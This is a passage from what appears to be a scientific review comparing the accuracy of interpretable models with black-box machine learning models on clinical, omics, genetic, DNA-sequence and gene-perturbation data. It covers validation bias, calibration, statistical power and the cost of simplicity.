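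- correcting for a rare outcome in one model only

Validation was the most common problem. In 48 of the 71 studies, it was unclear or possibly biased, often because the researchers had selected features or tuned the model's settings on all the data, including the test cases.

Choosing the version of a model with the best test score inflates that score, and flexible models benefit most because they have more settings to tune. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good versions of a neural network, and chance typically moves each version's test AUC by 0.03. If these errors were independent, the highest test AUC would on average be almost 0.06 above the true value. An ordinary logistic regression has no settings to tune, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

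Other flaws weaken the regression models. Twenty studies grouped some or all continuous measurements into categories for logistic regression, and only seven checked whether a curve would fit better than a straight line. Such grouping also reduced accuracy in the pneumonia study.

The review can't show that these faults produced the whole lead of 0.34, because the two groups of comparisons also covered different diseases and datasets. But the lead disappears in the fairer comparisons, as one would expect if poor methods caused most of it.

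### What a difference in AUC means for patients

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop a complication, and accepts false alarms for 90 of the other 900. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.80 will identify about 46 of the 100. A model with an AUC of 0.81 will identify about 48, and one with an AUC of 0.85 about 57.

In this example, a difference of 0.01 therefore amounts to about two patients, and a difference of 0.05 to about eleven. Whether two more patients justify using a black box depends on what doctors can do for them.

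Researchers looking for mechanisms can use the gap in AUC between a simple model and a black-box model as a clue to what the simple model leaves out. A gap of 0.05 in a large study suggests that the data contain curves, thresholds or interactions that the simple model can't represent, but a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence because a different random split of the same data can easily change an AUC by that much.

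### Public benchmark datasets

The cost of comprehensibility is the difference in performance between the best black-box model on a dataset and the best model that a person can read. Researchers have measured it on 90 public datasets from many fields, each with two possible outcomes. They limited the readable models to seven nodes in a tree, seven rules in a list or seven coefficients in a regression.

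The best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of the datasets. The gap was small on most datasets, but on a few it was very large, and on a few others the readable model won by a wide margin. The average gap over many datasets is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on a new one. The black box's advantage tended to be larger where a linear boundary separated the two classes poorly and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, which fits the theory about noise.

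The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, so chance inflated both scores. They also trained the small models on the black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. This narrowed the gap slightly on the datasets where black boxes led, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 public datasets, using nine methods to predict numbers and seven to predict classes. They ranked the methods only against each other, so their results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable method instead of a black box.

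For predicting numbers, the methods ranked clearly, with explainable boosting machines, which are additive models like the one for pneumonia, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, at the top. For predicting classes, the usual task in diagnosis, no method was consistently ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which would do best. A medical researcher therefore has to try several, since an additive model or a tree may do well even if a logistic regression does badly.

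### Results on individual clinical datasets

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports AUCs for many methods on the same clinical data, including XGBoost and TabPFN. XGBoost builds an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of simulated tables. It takes a study's patients and their outcomes as input and predicts risks for new patients without further training.

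The table shows 12 of the paper's 14 classification tasks. The last five use intensive care records from two large American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | TabPFN, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease (ILP) | 0.757 | 0.727 | 0.758 |
| Brain tumour grade (GGCM) | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| AIDS | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Seriously ill patients (SUPPORT2) | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.848 |
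| Diabetes | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.635 |
| COVID-19 | 0.727 | 0.784 | 0.743 |
| Kidney | 0.688 | 0.865 | 0.818 |
| Urinary infection, MIMIC-IV | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Ventilator pneumonia, MIMIC-IV | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.783 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
| Urinary infection, eICU | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.641 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.940 | 0.983 | 0.821 |

Logistic regression beats XGBoost or comes within 0.01 AUC of it on seven of the 12 tasks. It does clearly worse on the other five: diabetes, COVID-19, kidney disease and both sepsis tasks. The kidney result is the least certain, because the AUCs of two other boosted-tree methods varied by about 0.11 between runs on that dataset.

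On sepsis in eICU, logistic regression is further behind XGBoost than it appears from the AUCs. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, XGBoost ranks the pair wrongly 1.7% of the time, compared with 6% for logistic regression. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is more informative when the condition is rare. Averaged over all thresholds, precision was about 0.76 for XGBoost and 0.58 for logistic regression.

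Some of this advantage may arise because a flexible model is better at detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, rather than because it captures more of the biology. The eICU features include diagnoses and treatments from the first 12 hours in intensive care, and the outcome definition also uses treatments. The MIMIC-IV task leaves a 24-hour gap between the last measurement and the period it predicts, and XGBoost's lead is smaller there, at 0.028 compared with 0.043 in eICU. The databases also differ in other ways, so the smaller lead is only weak evidence for this explanation.

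The comparison also leaves out additive models and optimal trees. Where logistic regression did worse, a linear model was not enough, but an interpretable model that fits curves might have recovered part of the difference.

On some outcomes, no model does well. In *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, Sharma, Thompson and colleagues (2025) used 32 features to predict which of 5,371 patients in an Australian hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.62, a random forest and a neural network 0.60, and XGBoost 0.55. A four-item score that staff can add up by hand had an AUC of 0.61. The best of the models they classed as machine learning was a lasso, at 0.63, which Christodoulou and colleagues would have counted as logistic regression. When every method has about the same low AUC, the most likely explanation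 is that the records lack the information needed to predict the outcome, and a more complex model can't supply it.

### Newer pretrained models

TabPFN's poor results on eICU come from an older version, which its developers had validated on tables of up to 10,000 rows. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the version released in May 2026 handles up to a million rows with 200 features. On general benchmarks, it beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. This makes it a stronger black box than any in the 2019 review, so that review understates what complex models can now do with tabular data.

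These benchmarks cover many kinds of tables, so they don't show how far TabPFN-3 would beat a good logistic regression on patient records. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) give some indirect evidence in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*. They replaced part of each of eight pretrained models, including TabPFN-3, with a single linear map from that part's input to its output. They then tested the modified models on 171 datasets, eight of them clinical.

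Replacing half of a model's blocks, the repeated units that make up most of the network, lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002. Keeping just one of TabPFN-3's 24 blocks lowered its AUC by only 0.009 on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database. The largest average loss from keeping a single block was on an artificial dataset whose outcome follows a logical rule about several features. Most of the real datasets apparently contain no pattern that requires so many blocks.

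The shortened network still has millions of weights, so it isn't readable. Its performance also doesn't show that a logistic regression would have done as well, because the remaining parts can still represent curves and interactions.

### Why small studies can't show equivalence

Medical papers often find no significant difference between a simple model and a complex one, and readers may take this to mean that the two are equally good. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, Juković, Stošić and colleagues (2026) calculated whether their data could support that conclusion.

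Researchers studied 78 patients in Serbia who had surgery for a chronic subdural haematoma, a slow bleed between the brain and its outer covering. Six months later, 50 had recovered well and 28 had not. They trained six models on five features and tested them by cross-validation. The AUCs ranged from 0.870 for a random forest to 0.885 for XGBoost, with logistic regression at 0.881. None of the differences was statistically significant.

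The study had 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, for a gap of about 0.031 between the best and worst models. The observed gap was 0.015, about half that. Juković and colleagues conclude that their data could not have distinguished the models even if they really differed.

The comparison between logistic regression and XGBoost is even less certain. Their AUCs differ by 0.004 with a p-value of 0.90, which implies a standard error of about 0.03. Either model's true AUC could be higher by up to about 0.06, and the study could have reliably detected only a gap of roughly 0.09 or more. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.06 would mean finding a dozen more of the 100 patients with complications.

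To show that two models are equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.02, and then find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many patients. If logistic regression and XGBoost were equally good, a study would need roughly 2,000 patients like these to have an 80% chance of showing it. More than half the studies in the 2019 review had fewer patients than that.

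Juković and colleagues recommend a logistic model because it is simpler, which is a reasonable default when the data don't show which model is better. A version with only three features had an AUC of 0.903.

The haematoma study also shows the risk of inferring mechanisms from accurate models. The strongest feature by far was a doctor's rating of how well the patient functioned before surgery, and the outcome was another rating of functioning six months later. The models had mostly learned that patients who function well before surgery tend to function well after it. Without the pre-surgery rating, the AUC fell to 0.779 for logistic regression and 0.726 for XGBoost.

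### Calibration

As the ADNEX example showed, a model can rank patients well and still estimate their risks incorrectly. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome. Of the 71 studies in the 2019 review, 56 did not address calibration.

Boosted trees can be badly calibrated. In the readmission study, XGBoost failed a calibration test by a wide margin until Sharma and colleagues rescaled its predicted risks. *ASD-Bench* (2026) compared models for identifying autism. The boosting method AdaBoost classified people about as well as the other models, but its probabilities were off by 19 to 30 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 to 7 points for TabPFN.

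Logistic regression can also predict risks that are too extreme. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, and below 1 when they are too extreme. The five-feature logistic regression in the haematoma study had a slope of 0.69. If the model were otherwise correct, a predicted risk of 80% would correspond to a true risk of about 72%, and a predicted risk of 20% to about 28%. The three-feature version had a slope of 0.83, and XGBoost had a slope of 0.94. A slope below 1 also means that the coefficients of a logistic regression are too large overall, so anyone who interprets them will overestimate the effects.

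Real patient data show who had the outcome, but not each patient's true risk. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients with known risks and compared a penalised logistic regression with three pretrained models. With 200 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, the regression was overconfident, with typical calibration slopes between 0.72 and 0.75. The pretrained model TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident.

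Even 3,000 patients were often too few to estimate risks accurately. The regression and the two better pretrained models gave approximately correct risks in 63% to 83% of simulated samples when 10% or 30% of patients had the outcome, but in only 35% to 50% when 3% had it. Ebrahim also tested the models on 1,000 randomly drawn study designs. Each pretrained model was clearly better calibrated than the regression in at least a quarter of the tests and clearly worse in none, so simplicity gave the regression no advantage in calibration.

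On four real clinical datasets, all the models predicted risks inaccurately when the outcome was rarer or more common in the new population than in the old one. Adjusting the predicted risks using data from 500 local patients largely corrected this. In the simulations, adjusting them using only 100 patients could make them less accurate, because the adjustment fitted noise in the small sample.

### Images and raw signals

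Everything so far concerns tables in which each column has a meaning. Rudin's claim that simple models rarely lose accuracy excludes image pixels. A chest X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, one per pixel. A logistic regression gives each pixel a fixed weight, but the same tumour can appear anywhere in the lung, so no single pixel is reliably bright in patients and dark in healthy people. If the patient stands a centimetre to the left, every part of the body shifts to different pixels, which have different weights.

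Raw signals pose the same problem. A standard ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), with 12 channels and 500 readings a second, contains 60,000 numbers. A heartbeat that comes a tenth of a second later shifts by 50 positions in each channel. Deep networks work on such data because they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position and combine the results over many layers. Simple models that use raw pixels or readings are not competitive with deep networks.

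One compromise is to let a network turn the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and fit a simple model to that. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) compares ways of doing this. On the longest embeddings, logistic regression classified 87.2% of cases correctly, compared with 85.8% for TabPFN, but logistic regression was less well calibrated. The difference in accuracy is small given how varied the datasets behind these averages are. The last step can therefore be simple, but that doesn't make the whole model readable. A radiologist can't interpret a coefficient for the 300th number in an embedding, because nobody has said what that number measures.

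Interpretable models for images and signals are therefore designed so that their intermediate quantities mean something. The oldest approach is to take measurements that experts already use, such as the heart rate and the width of each wave in an ECG, and give them to a regression or a tree. The resulting model is as readable as any other table-based model, but it can't find a pattern that nobody thought to measure.

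In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts named findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint in a knee X-ray, and a simple model then combines them into a diagnosis. Such models have graded arthritis of the knee about as accurately as ordinary networks. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that finding and get a new diagnosis. But the designers need training images with labels for every finding, and the part that detects the findings is still a black box. Its score for a finding can also carry information about the diagnosis beyond the finding itself.

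Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. In a mammogram, the network might classify a mass as suspicious because its edge resembles the edge of a known cancer, and show both images side by side. The sum is easy to follow, but how the network computes each similarity is hidden. It may have matched the two edges on brightness, even if a radiologist finds them alike in shape. To find out which property matters, a biologist would have to alter the images one property at a time and see when the similarity changes.

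## The accuracy cost in omics and genetic data

Omics data, like hospital records, usually come as tables, but with far more columns than rows. A gene expression study may have 20,000 features and only 200 patients. A weighted sum of that many genes can fit almost any set of diagnoses, so a black box can't fit the training data any better. It can predict better only if the patterns it learns are more likely to recur in new patients than those a regularised linear model learns.

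### Gene expression and multi-omics tables

*TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear model, tree ensembles and pretrained networks on 46 classification tasks. Most of the tasks are to predict a tumour's subtype. The features are gene activity, small RNA molecules, DNA methylation or copy number (how many copies of each gene a tumour has after gaining or losing DNA), and some tasks combine all four. The TabOmics model is a pretrained network like TabPFN, with 7.3 million weights.

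*GeneICL* (Bohl, Theus and colleagues, 2026) describes another network of this kind, but its simulated training tables imitate real gene expression. The paper's 27 classification tasks, with a median of 144 samples, use gene expression to predict harder outcomes, including treatment response and disease progression.

| Model | AUC, TabOmics benchmark | AUC, GeneICL benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.910 | 0.735 |
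| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.690 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost, CatBoost) | 0.915 | 0.705 |
| TabPFN (versions 3.5 and 3) | 0.942 | 0.726 |
| TabOmics | 0.943 | – |
| GeneICL | – | 0.742 |

In the TabOmics benchmark, two tasks that use copy number to classify brain and ovarian tumours pull down the elastic net's average AUC. It scored exactly 0.500 on both, probably because the penalty had removed every feature. The random forest reached 0.77 and 0.76 on the same data, so the elastic net missed real signal. Without those two tasks, the elastic net averages 0.929, slightly above XGBoost at 0.922 and the random forest at 0.921. López-García and colleagues tuned the elastic net's penalty but not the tree ensembles, so the comparison doesn't show that linear models are better than trees.

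The pretrained networks have a clearer advantage. TabOmics beat the elastic net on 41 of the 46 tasks, and its average without the two copy-number tasks is 0.949. The gap is narrow on gene expression, where the task is partly circular. Researchers define breast cancer subtypes by the activity of 50 genes, so a model that has those genes as features already has the data used to define the subtypes.

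In the GeneICL benchmark, the elastic net's AUC was within 0.007 of the best model's. It did better than the tree ensembles, which Bohl and colleagues had also tuned, and better than five large networks pretrained on gene expression data, whose AUCs ranged from 0.613 to 0.684. On 25 further tasks with numerical outcomes, mostly the sensitivity of cancer cells to drugs, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.500 for the elastic net, 0.528 for GeneICL and 0.448 for CatBoost. Bohl and colleagues don't know whether the small margin over linear models is due to the limits of a few hundred expression profiles or the limits of current networks.

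An elastic net can still use hundreds of genes, and López-García and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost with a shorter list. On eight gene expression tasks, they used TabOmics to rank the genes and fitted a logistic regression to the top 50. Its average AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.953 for a logistic regression on all the genes and 0.972 for TabOmics. Fifty genes picked at random reached 0.884, a result similar to that of the random signatures in breast cancer. The lists were also unstable, as two top-100 lists from different parts of the same data typically shared only about half their genes.

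### Networks of interacting genes

Genes and proteins act on one another, so a model that includes their connections might predict better. A graph neural network takes a map of links between genes and repeatedly updates each gene's value using those of its neighbours. In *OmicsGBench*, Cornelis, Mathe and colleagues (2026) tested eight such networks on six datasets of 464 to 711 people. They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases that the model finds.

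| Outcome and data | Elastic net | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Response to exercise, blood proteins | 0.539 | 0.557 |
| Tuberculosis, antibodies | 0.694 | 0.698 |
| Dementia in a Parkinson's study, gene activity | 0.590 | 0.579 |
| Alzheimer's disease, gene activity | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| Smoking, DNA methylation | 0.634 | 0.673 |
| Breast cancer subtype, DNA methylation | 0.812 | 0.801 |

The right-hand column shows the highest of eight test scores, which gives the graph networks an advantage. They still lead on only three datasets, and their lead is larger than the usual variation between test sets only on smoking. When Cornelis and colleagues averaged the ten best versions of each network, a graph network came first on five datasets, but by no more than 0.03. They did not average linear models in the same way.

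Two further experiments suggest why the links add so little. Cornelis and colleagues replaced links estimated from the data with known interactions between proteins, and accuracy did not consistently improve. They also changed the last step of the networks to average over all the genes instead of giving each gene its own weights. On three of the datasets, this lowered the scores of most networks, by 0.04 to 0.07 on average. Much of the information evidently lies in which genes or proteins are high or low, and an elastic net uses that directly.

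The benchmark included only networks that use the same map for every patient. A map that differed between patients might be more useful.

### Protein levels from gene activity

Cells make proteins from RNA copies of their genes, but the amount of RNA predicts the amount of protein only moderately well. In their study of 940 cancer cell lines, Schlüter and Schönhuth compared ridge regression with random forests on 100 randomly chosen proteins and found that ridge regression predicted 88 of them better.

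The gene selection probably favored ridge regression because, apart from the gene that codes for the protein, the researchers added genes only if they improved a ridge regression. A gene that matters only above some threshold, or only in combination with another, was unlikely to be selected, so the random forests were given genes chosen to suit a linear model. The researchers also selected genes using the same cell lines they later used for testing, which makes both methods look more accurate than they are.

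The linear models became less accurate for 90 of the 100 proteins when Schlüter and Schönhuth chose from all 37,602 genes instead of their usual 8,423, whose proteins were also in the data. Most of the additional genes presumably added little new information but gave more chance patterns to select.

### Gut bacteria

Topçuoğlu, Lesniak and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Effective Application of Machine Learning to Microbiome-Based Classification Problems*, tried to detect bowel cancer and advanced precancerous growths from bacteria in stool. They used samples from 490 people, 229 of whom had either condition. The features were the amounts of 6,920 groups of bacteria, each defined by nearly identical DNA in one marker gene. They randomly split the data into training and test sets 100 times and fitted seven models each time.

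| Model | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.695 |
| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 0.680 |
| XGBoost | 0.679 |
| Linear support vector machine, ridge penalty | 0.678 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundary | 0.668 |
| Linear support vector machine, lasso penalty | 0.650 |
| Single decision tree | 0.601 |

The random forest beat logistic regression in 75 of the 100 splits of the data into training and test sets, but its advantage was small compared with the variation between splits. The forest's AUC ranged from 0.593 to 0.810, depending on which 97 people were in the test set. Training took 83.2 hours for the forest and 12 minutes for the regression.

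Topçuoğlu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between complexity and performance may be less severe than people think, and they call the ridge regression one of the most interpretable models. Its form is readable, but it gives a weight to nearly all of the 6,920 groups. The models simple enough for a person to take in as a whole did worse. The model with the lasso penalty, which produces a shorter list, scored 0.045 below the forest, and the single tree scored 0.094 below it. Different people can have different bacteria doing the same job, so a model that adds up many weak signals has an advantage over one that relies on a few species.

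The models also ranked different bacteria as important. Only two of the ridge regression's top 20 groups were also in the random forest's top 20. Shuffling the values of one species of *Peptostreptococcus* lowered the AUC from 0.601 to 0.525 in the single tree, but only from 0.695 to 0.680 in the forest, because other bacteria carried much the same information. Topçuoğlu and colleagues take negative weights in the linear models as signs of protective bacteria, but a suppressor could also have a negative weight.

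Other studies of bowel disease show that other factors often matter more than the choice of model. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) lists AUCs from 0.61 to 0.98 for microbiome models tested on their own population and from 0.70 to 0.87 in external validation. In one study of bowel cancer in younger adults, adding metabolites, the small molecules made by the body's chemistry, raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.98. The best model can also depend on the data. In *Deciphering microbial and metabolic influences in gastrointestinal diseases* (2025), random forests did best on bacteria, while the lasso did best on metabolites for stomach and bowel cancer.

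### Genetic risk

A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy. The score is a linear model, but it may have too many terms for anyone to read through.

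*Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (2025) compares linear regression with neural networks on 28 traits in the UK Biobank. The networks detected small non-linear effects, but linear regression predicted better, from genetic variants alone and from variants combined with environmental factors.

Adding up the effects of genes works well even though genes interact in cells, and the reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose that 10% of the copies of a gene in the population are a certain variant, and that one copy affects a trait as much as two. A linear score can't represent this exactly, but it captures 95% of the variation the variant causes, because only 1% of people have two copies.

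Interactions between variants can also look additive. Suppose two variants affect a trait only in people who carry both, and three-quarters of the population carry each one. A model that adds a separate effect for each variant captures 86% of the resulting variation, because most people who carry one also carry the other. If only 19% of people carry each variant, the share falls to 32%. But fewer than 4% of people then have both, so the interaction contributes little to variation across the population. A linear score can therefore predict well even when the biology involves many interactions, so its accuracy is not evidence that genes act independently.

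A network may also find an interaction that has no biological basis. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together (linkage disequilibrium), and most studies measure only some of the variants. Suppose an unmeasured variant raises the risk of a disease and occurs only on chromosomes that carry both marker 1 and marker 2. The two markers together predict the variant well, but neither does alone. A network will learn an interaction between the markers, although the unmeasured variant raises the risk by itself. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches* controlled for this effect and concluded that it confounds the apparent benefit of networks.

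Neural networks do predict better in some studies. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* covers eight traits in 413,736 UK Biobank participants, and its network beat the lasso by 0.04 AUC for type 1 diabetes. This disease is probably an exception to the rule that genetic effects add up. Much of the inherited risk comes from the HLA immune genes, and people with one copy each of two risky versions, DR3 and DR4, are at higher risk than people with two copies of either. A linear score always places the mixed pair halfway between the two matching pairs, so it can't rank the mixed pair highest.

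The review *Machine Learning to Advance Human Genome-Wide Association Studies* cites a neural network that predicted breast cancer better than linear scores and another that did slightly better for Alzheimer's disease. In *Stacked neural network for predicting polygenic risk score* (2024), Kim, Kang and colleagues, who work for the company Genoplan, combined several networks, each trained on variants that passed a different threshold of statistical significance. The combination predicted breast cancer, prostate cancer, height and body mass index better than traditional scores did. It also outperformed a single deep network, so some of the gain may have come from combining models, which can also be done with linear scores.

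### Raw DNA sequence

Polygenic scores use variants that geneticists have already located and counted. When the task is instead to predict what a stretch of DNA does from its sequence alone, simple models are clearly less accurate than black-box models.

A DNA sequence is a string of four bases, written A, C, G and T. The most direct linear model has four yes-or-no features for each position, one per base. Suppose a protein switches on a gene by binding to the pattern TGACTCA anywhere in a stretch of 1,000 bases. The pattern can start at 994 places. If all are equally likely, the presence of the pattern changes the chance of a G at position 500 by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a single base carries almost no information. The model also adds up the contribution of each base separately, so it can't require all seven to occur together in the right order. A linear model on pixels has the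 same problem with a tumour that can appear anywhere in an X-ray.

Older methods kept the arithmetic simple and changed the features. A motif model slides a short table of weights along the sequence and records the best match. The kernel method gkm-SVM counts short subsequences, allowing for gaps, and weights each count. Both can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs, but they capture little about how patterns combine or how far apart they are.

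Deep networks learn patterns and their combinations from the data. In 2015, Zhou and Troyanskaya compared how well their network, DeepSEA, and gkm-SVM predicted where proteins bind to DNA. The median AUC was about 0.96 for DeepSEA and 0.90 for gkm-SVM.

Newer networks use much longer sequences. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind published in 2026, takes up to a million bases and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including gene activity and how cells cut and join RNA. It matched or beat the best competing model in at least 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of genetic variants. Those competitors were mostly deep networks too, which shows that researchers no longer treat simple models as serious rivals on this problem. It also means the tests don't measure the accuracy gap between AlphaGenome and a simple model.

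### Protein structure

The gap is at least as large for protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds so that two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch. Before deep learning, researchers looked for such contacts by comparing related proteins from many species. If a change at one position tends to come with a change at another, the two may be in contact. A statistical model of pairs of positions can capture these paired changes, and each of its terms has a clear meaning. But the model needs many related proteins, and it produces a list of likely contacts, which is far from a complete structure.

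In a 2020 competition to predict protein structures that were not yet public, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry, which also relied on deep networks, had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

### What makes simplicity expensive

Simple models lose the most accuracy where individual features, such as DNA bases or pixels, have no meaning by themselves. A gene's activity level, by contrast, is already the result of a long calculation, in which software matches millions of RNA fragments to known genes and counts them. The success of gkm-SVM, a linear model of subsequence counts, shows that part of the loss comes from the features rather than the linear form. A researcher who can define good features may therefore recover much of the lost accuracy and keep a readable model.

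Interactions matter most when the features involved don't predict the outcome individually. López-García and colleagues report results for madelon, an artificial dataset whose outcome depends on interactions between a few features among many irrelevant ones. The AUC was 0.639 for the elastic net, 0.755 for the random forest, 0.852 for XGBoost and 0.970 for TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained network. No real dataset in the benchmark shows such a steady increase in AUC across these models.

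Real gene expression data contain non-linear signal. Heil, Crawford and Greene (2023), in *The effect of non-linear signal in classification problems using gene expression*, predicted which tissue a sample came from and the sex of its donor. When they removed the linear signal from the data, logistic regression failed but neural networks could still make the predictions. On the original data, however, the networks did not always beat logistic regression despite the non-linear signal, which a model does not need where linear patterns carry the same information.

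Sample size limits which interactions a study can detect. If 20,000 genes had nothing to do with an outcome, the strongest correlation between any one of them and the outcome in 200 patients would be about 0.3 by chance. For the products of all 200 million pairs of those genes, it would be about 0.4, so a real interaction would have to be stronger than that to stand out. With 400,000 people, it would need a correlation of only about 0.01. Sequence networks have even more data, because one genome supplies millions of stretches of DNA, each with its own measurements.

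Noise makes the difficulty worse, and the two benchmarks of expression and multi-omics data are consistent with this. The elastic net trailed the best network by 0.033 in the benchmark where most outcomes were tumour subtypes, which are close to the molecular measurements, and by 0.007 in the one where most were clinical outcomes such as response to treatment. The benchmarks also differ in their data and tuning, so noise may not be the only cause of the smaller gap.

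As the polygenic scores show, a large sample doesn't guarantee that a complex model will be more accurate than a simple one. The result also depends on the question, even when the data are the same kind of DNA. In 2023, Sasse and colleagues tested Enformer, an earlier sequence network from DeepMind, on differences in gene activity between people. Enformer is good at predicting which genes in the genome are active, but for many genes it got the direction of the difference between people wrong. An elastic net fitted to the variants near each gene did better. Predicting differences between genes requires a model of how DNA patterns work together, which the network can learn from the whole genome. Differences between people at one gene often depend on a few variants, and a weighted sum can capture their effects without modeling the patterns around them.

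## Predicting the effect of altering a gene

Most of the comparisons so far used measurements of people and cells that researchers had not altered. The search for drug targets, however, depends on knowing what changing a gene does. Laboratories can now change thousands of genes, and the best-documented dispute in biology between simple and deep models is about predicting the results.

In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers alter the activity of genes in a large batch of cells, raising it with CRISPRa or lowering it with CRISPRi, then measure the RNA in each cell. Biologists call each alteration a perturbation. Averaging the cells that received the same perturbation gives a profile of how active every other gene became. A model has to predict this profile for a perturbation that is missing from its training data. Good predictions would save a lot of work, because there are too many pairs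 of genes to test them all and many human cell types don't grow well in a laboratory.

Several deep networks have been used to predict the effect of altering a gene. GEARS uses a map of known relations between genes. scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer are foundation models, networks pretrained on the gene activity of millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the claim by Geneformer's developers that the model "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics". A model with such an understanding should be able to predict how a gene network responds when one of its genes is altered.

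### Altering two genes at once

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (the three above plus scBERT and UCE) and two other deep models, GEARS and CPA. The data came from Norman and colleagues, who had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

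The main baseline adds up the effects of the two genes:

predicted y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y is the logarithm of another gene's activity. Suppose that, in base 2, y is 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after activating gene A and 5.5 after activating gene B. The prediction for activating both is 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5. Adding effects on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the fold changes. Activating gene A doubles the activity and activating gene B raises it by 41%, so the predicted activity after activating both is about 2.8 times that in untreated cells. This baseline uses the measured effects of the single genes, has no parameters to fit and does not use the data on pairs. A second baseline predicts no change from untreated cells.

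All seven deep models had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual activity of the 1,000 most active genes. Other measures and other sets of genes gave the same overall result. Three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, but scGPT, scFoundation and GEARS were. The researchers asked every model's developers to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's predictions worse, so the paper reports the original results.

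### Predicting interactions

Two genes interact if the result of altering both differs from the additive prediction. In the example above, a measured value of 6.1 would indicate a buffering interaction, because the rise of 1.1 is smaller than the expected 1.5. A value of 7.2 would indicate a synergistic interaction, and a fall to 4.8 would indicate an opposite one. The additive baseline predicts 6.5 in every case, so it can't predict any of these interactions.

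Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 1,000 measured genes for each of the 124 pairs, or 124,000 possible interactions. They found 5,035 interactions, about 4%, allowing for 5% false positives. They then counted a deep model as predicting an interaction wherever its prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold, and tried every threshold.

None of the deep models was better at finding interactions than the baseline that predicts no change. That baseline differs most from the additive prediction where the single genes have the strongest combined effect, so it effectively predicts that strong effects will be buffered. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were rarely correct when they did.

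Two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions, whichever pair of genes was active. The single perturbations changed these two genes strongly, but most of the models predicted almost no change in them. Three of the models, scGPT, UCE and scBERT, predicted the same activity for most measured genes regardless of which genes the researchers had activated.

### Genes missing from the training data

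The additive baseline needs measurements of each gene alone. When nobody has altered a gene, GEARS relies on databases of gene function, and foundation models are supposed to use relations between genes that they learned in pretraining. For this task, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues built a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is a table of activity levels with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G holds ten numbers describing each measured gene, P holds ten numbers describing each perturbation, and W is a ten-by-ten table of weights linking the two. The last term, b, is each gene's average activity across the training perturbations. If each description were a single number, a gene value of 2, a weight of 0.6 and a perturbation value of 0.5 would give a prediction 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 above the gene's average.

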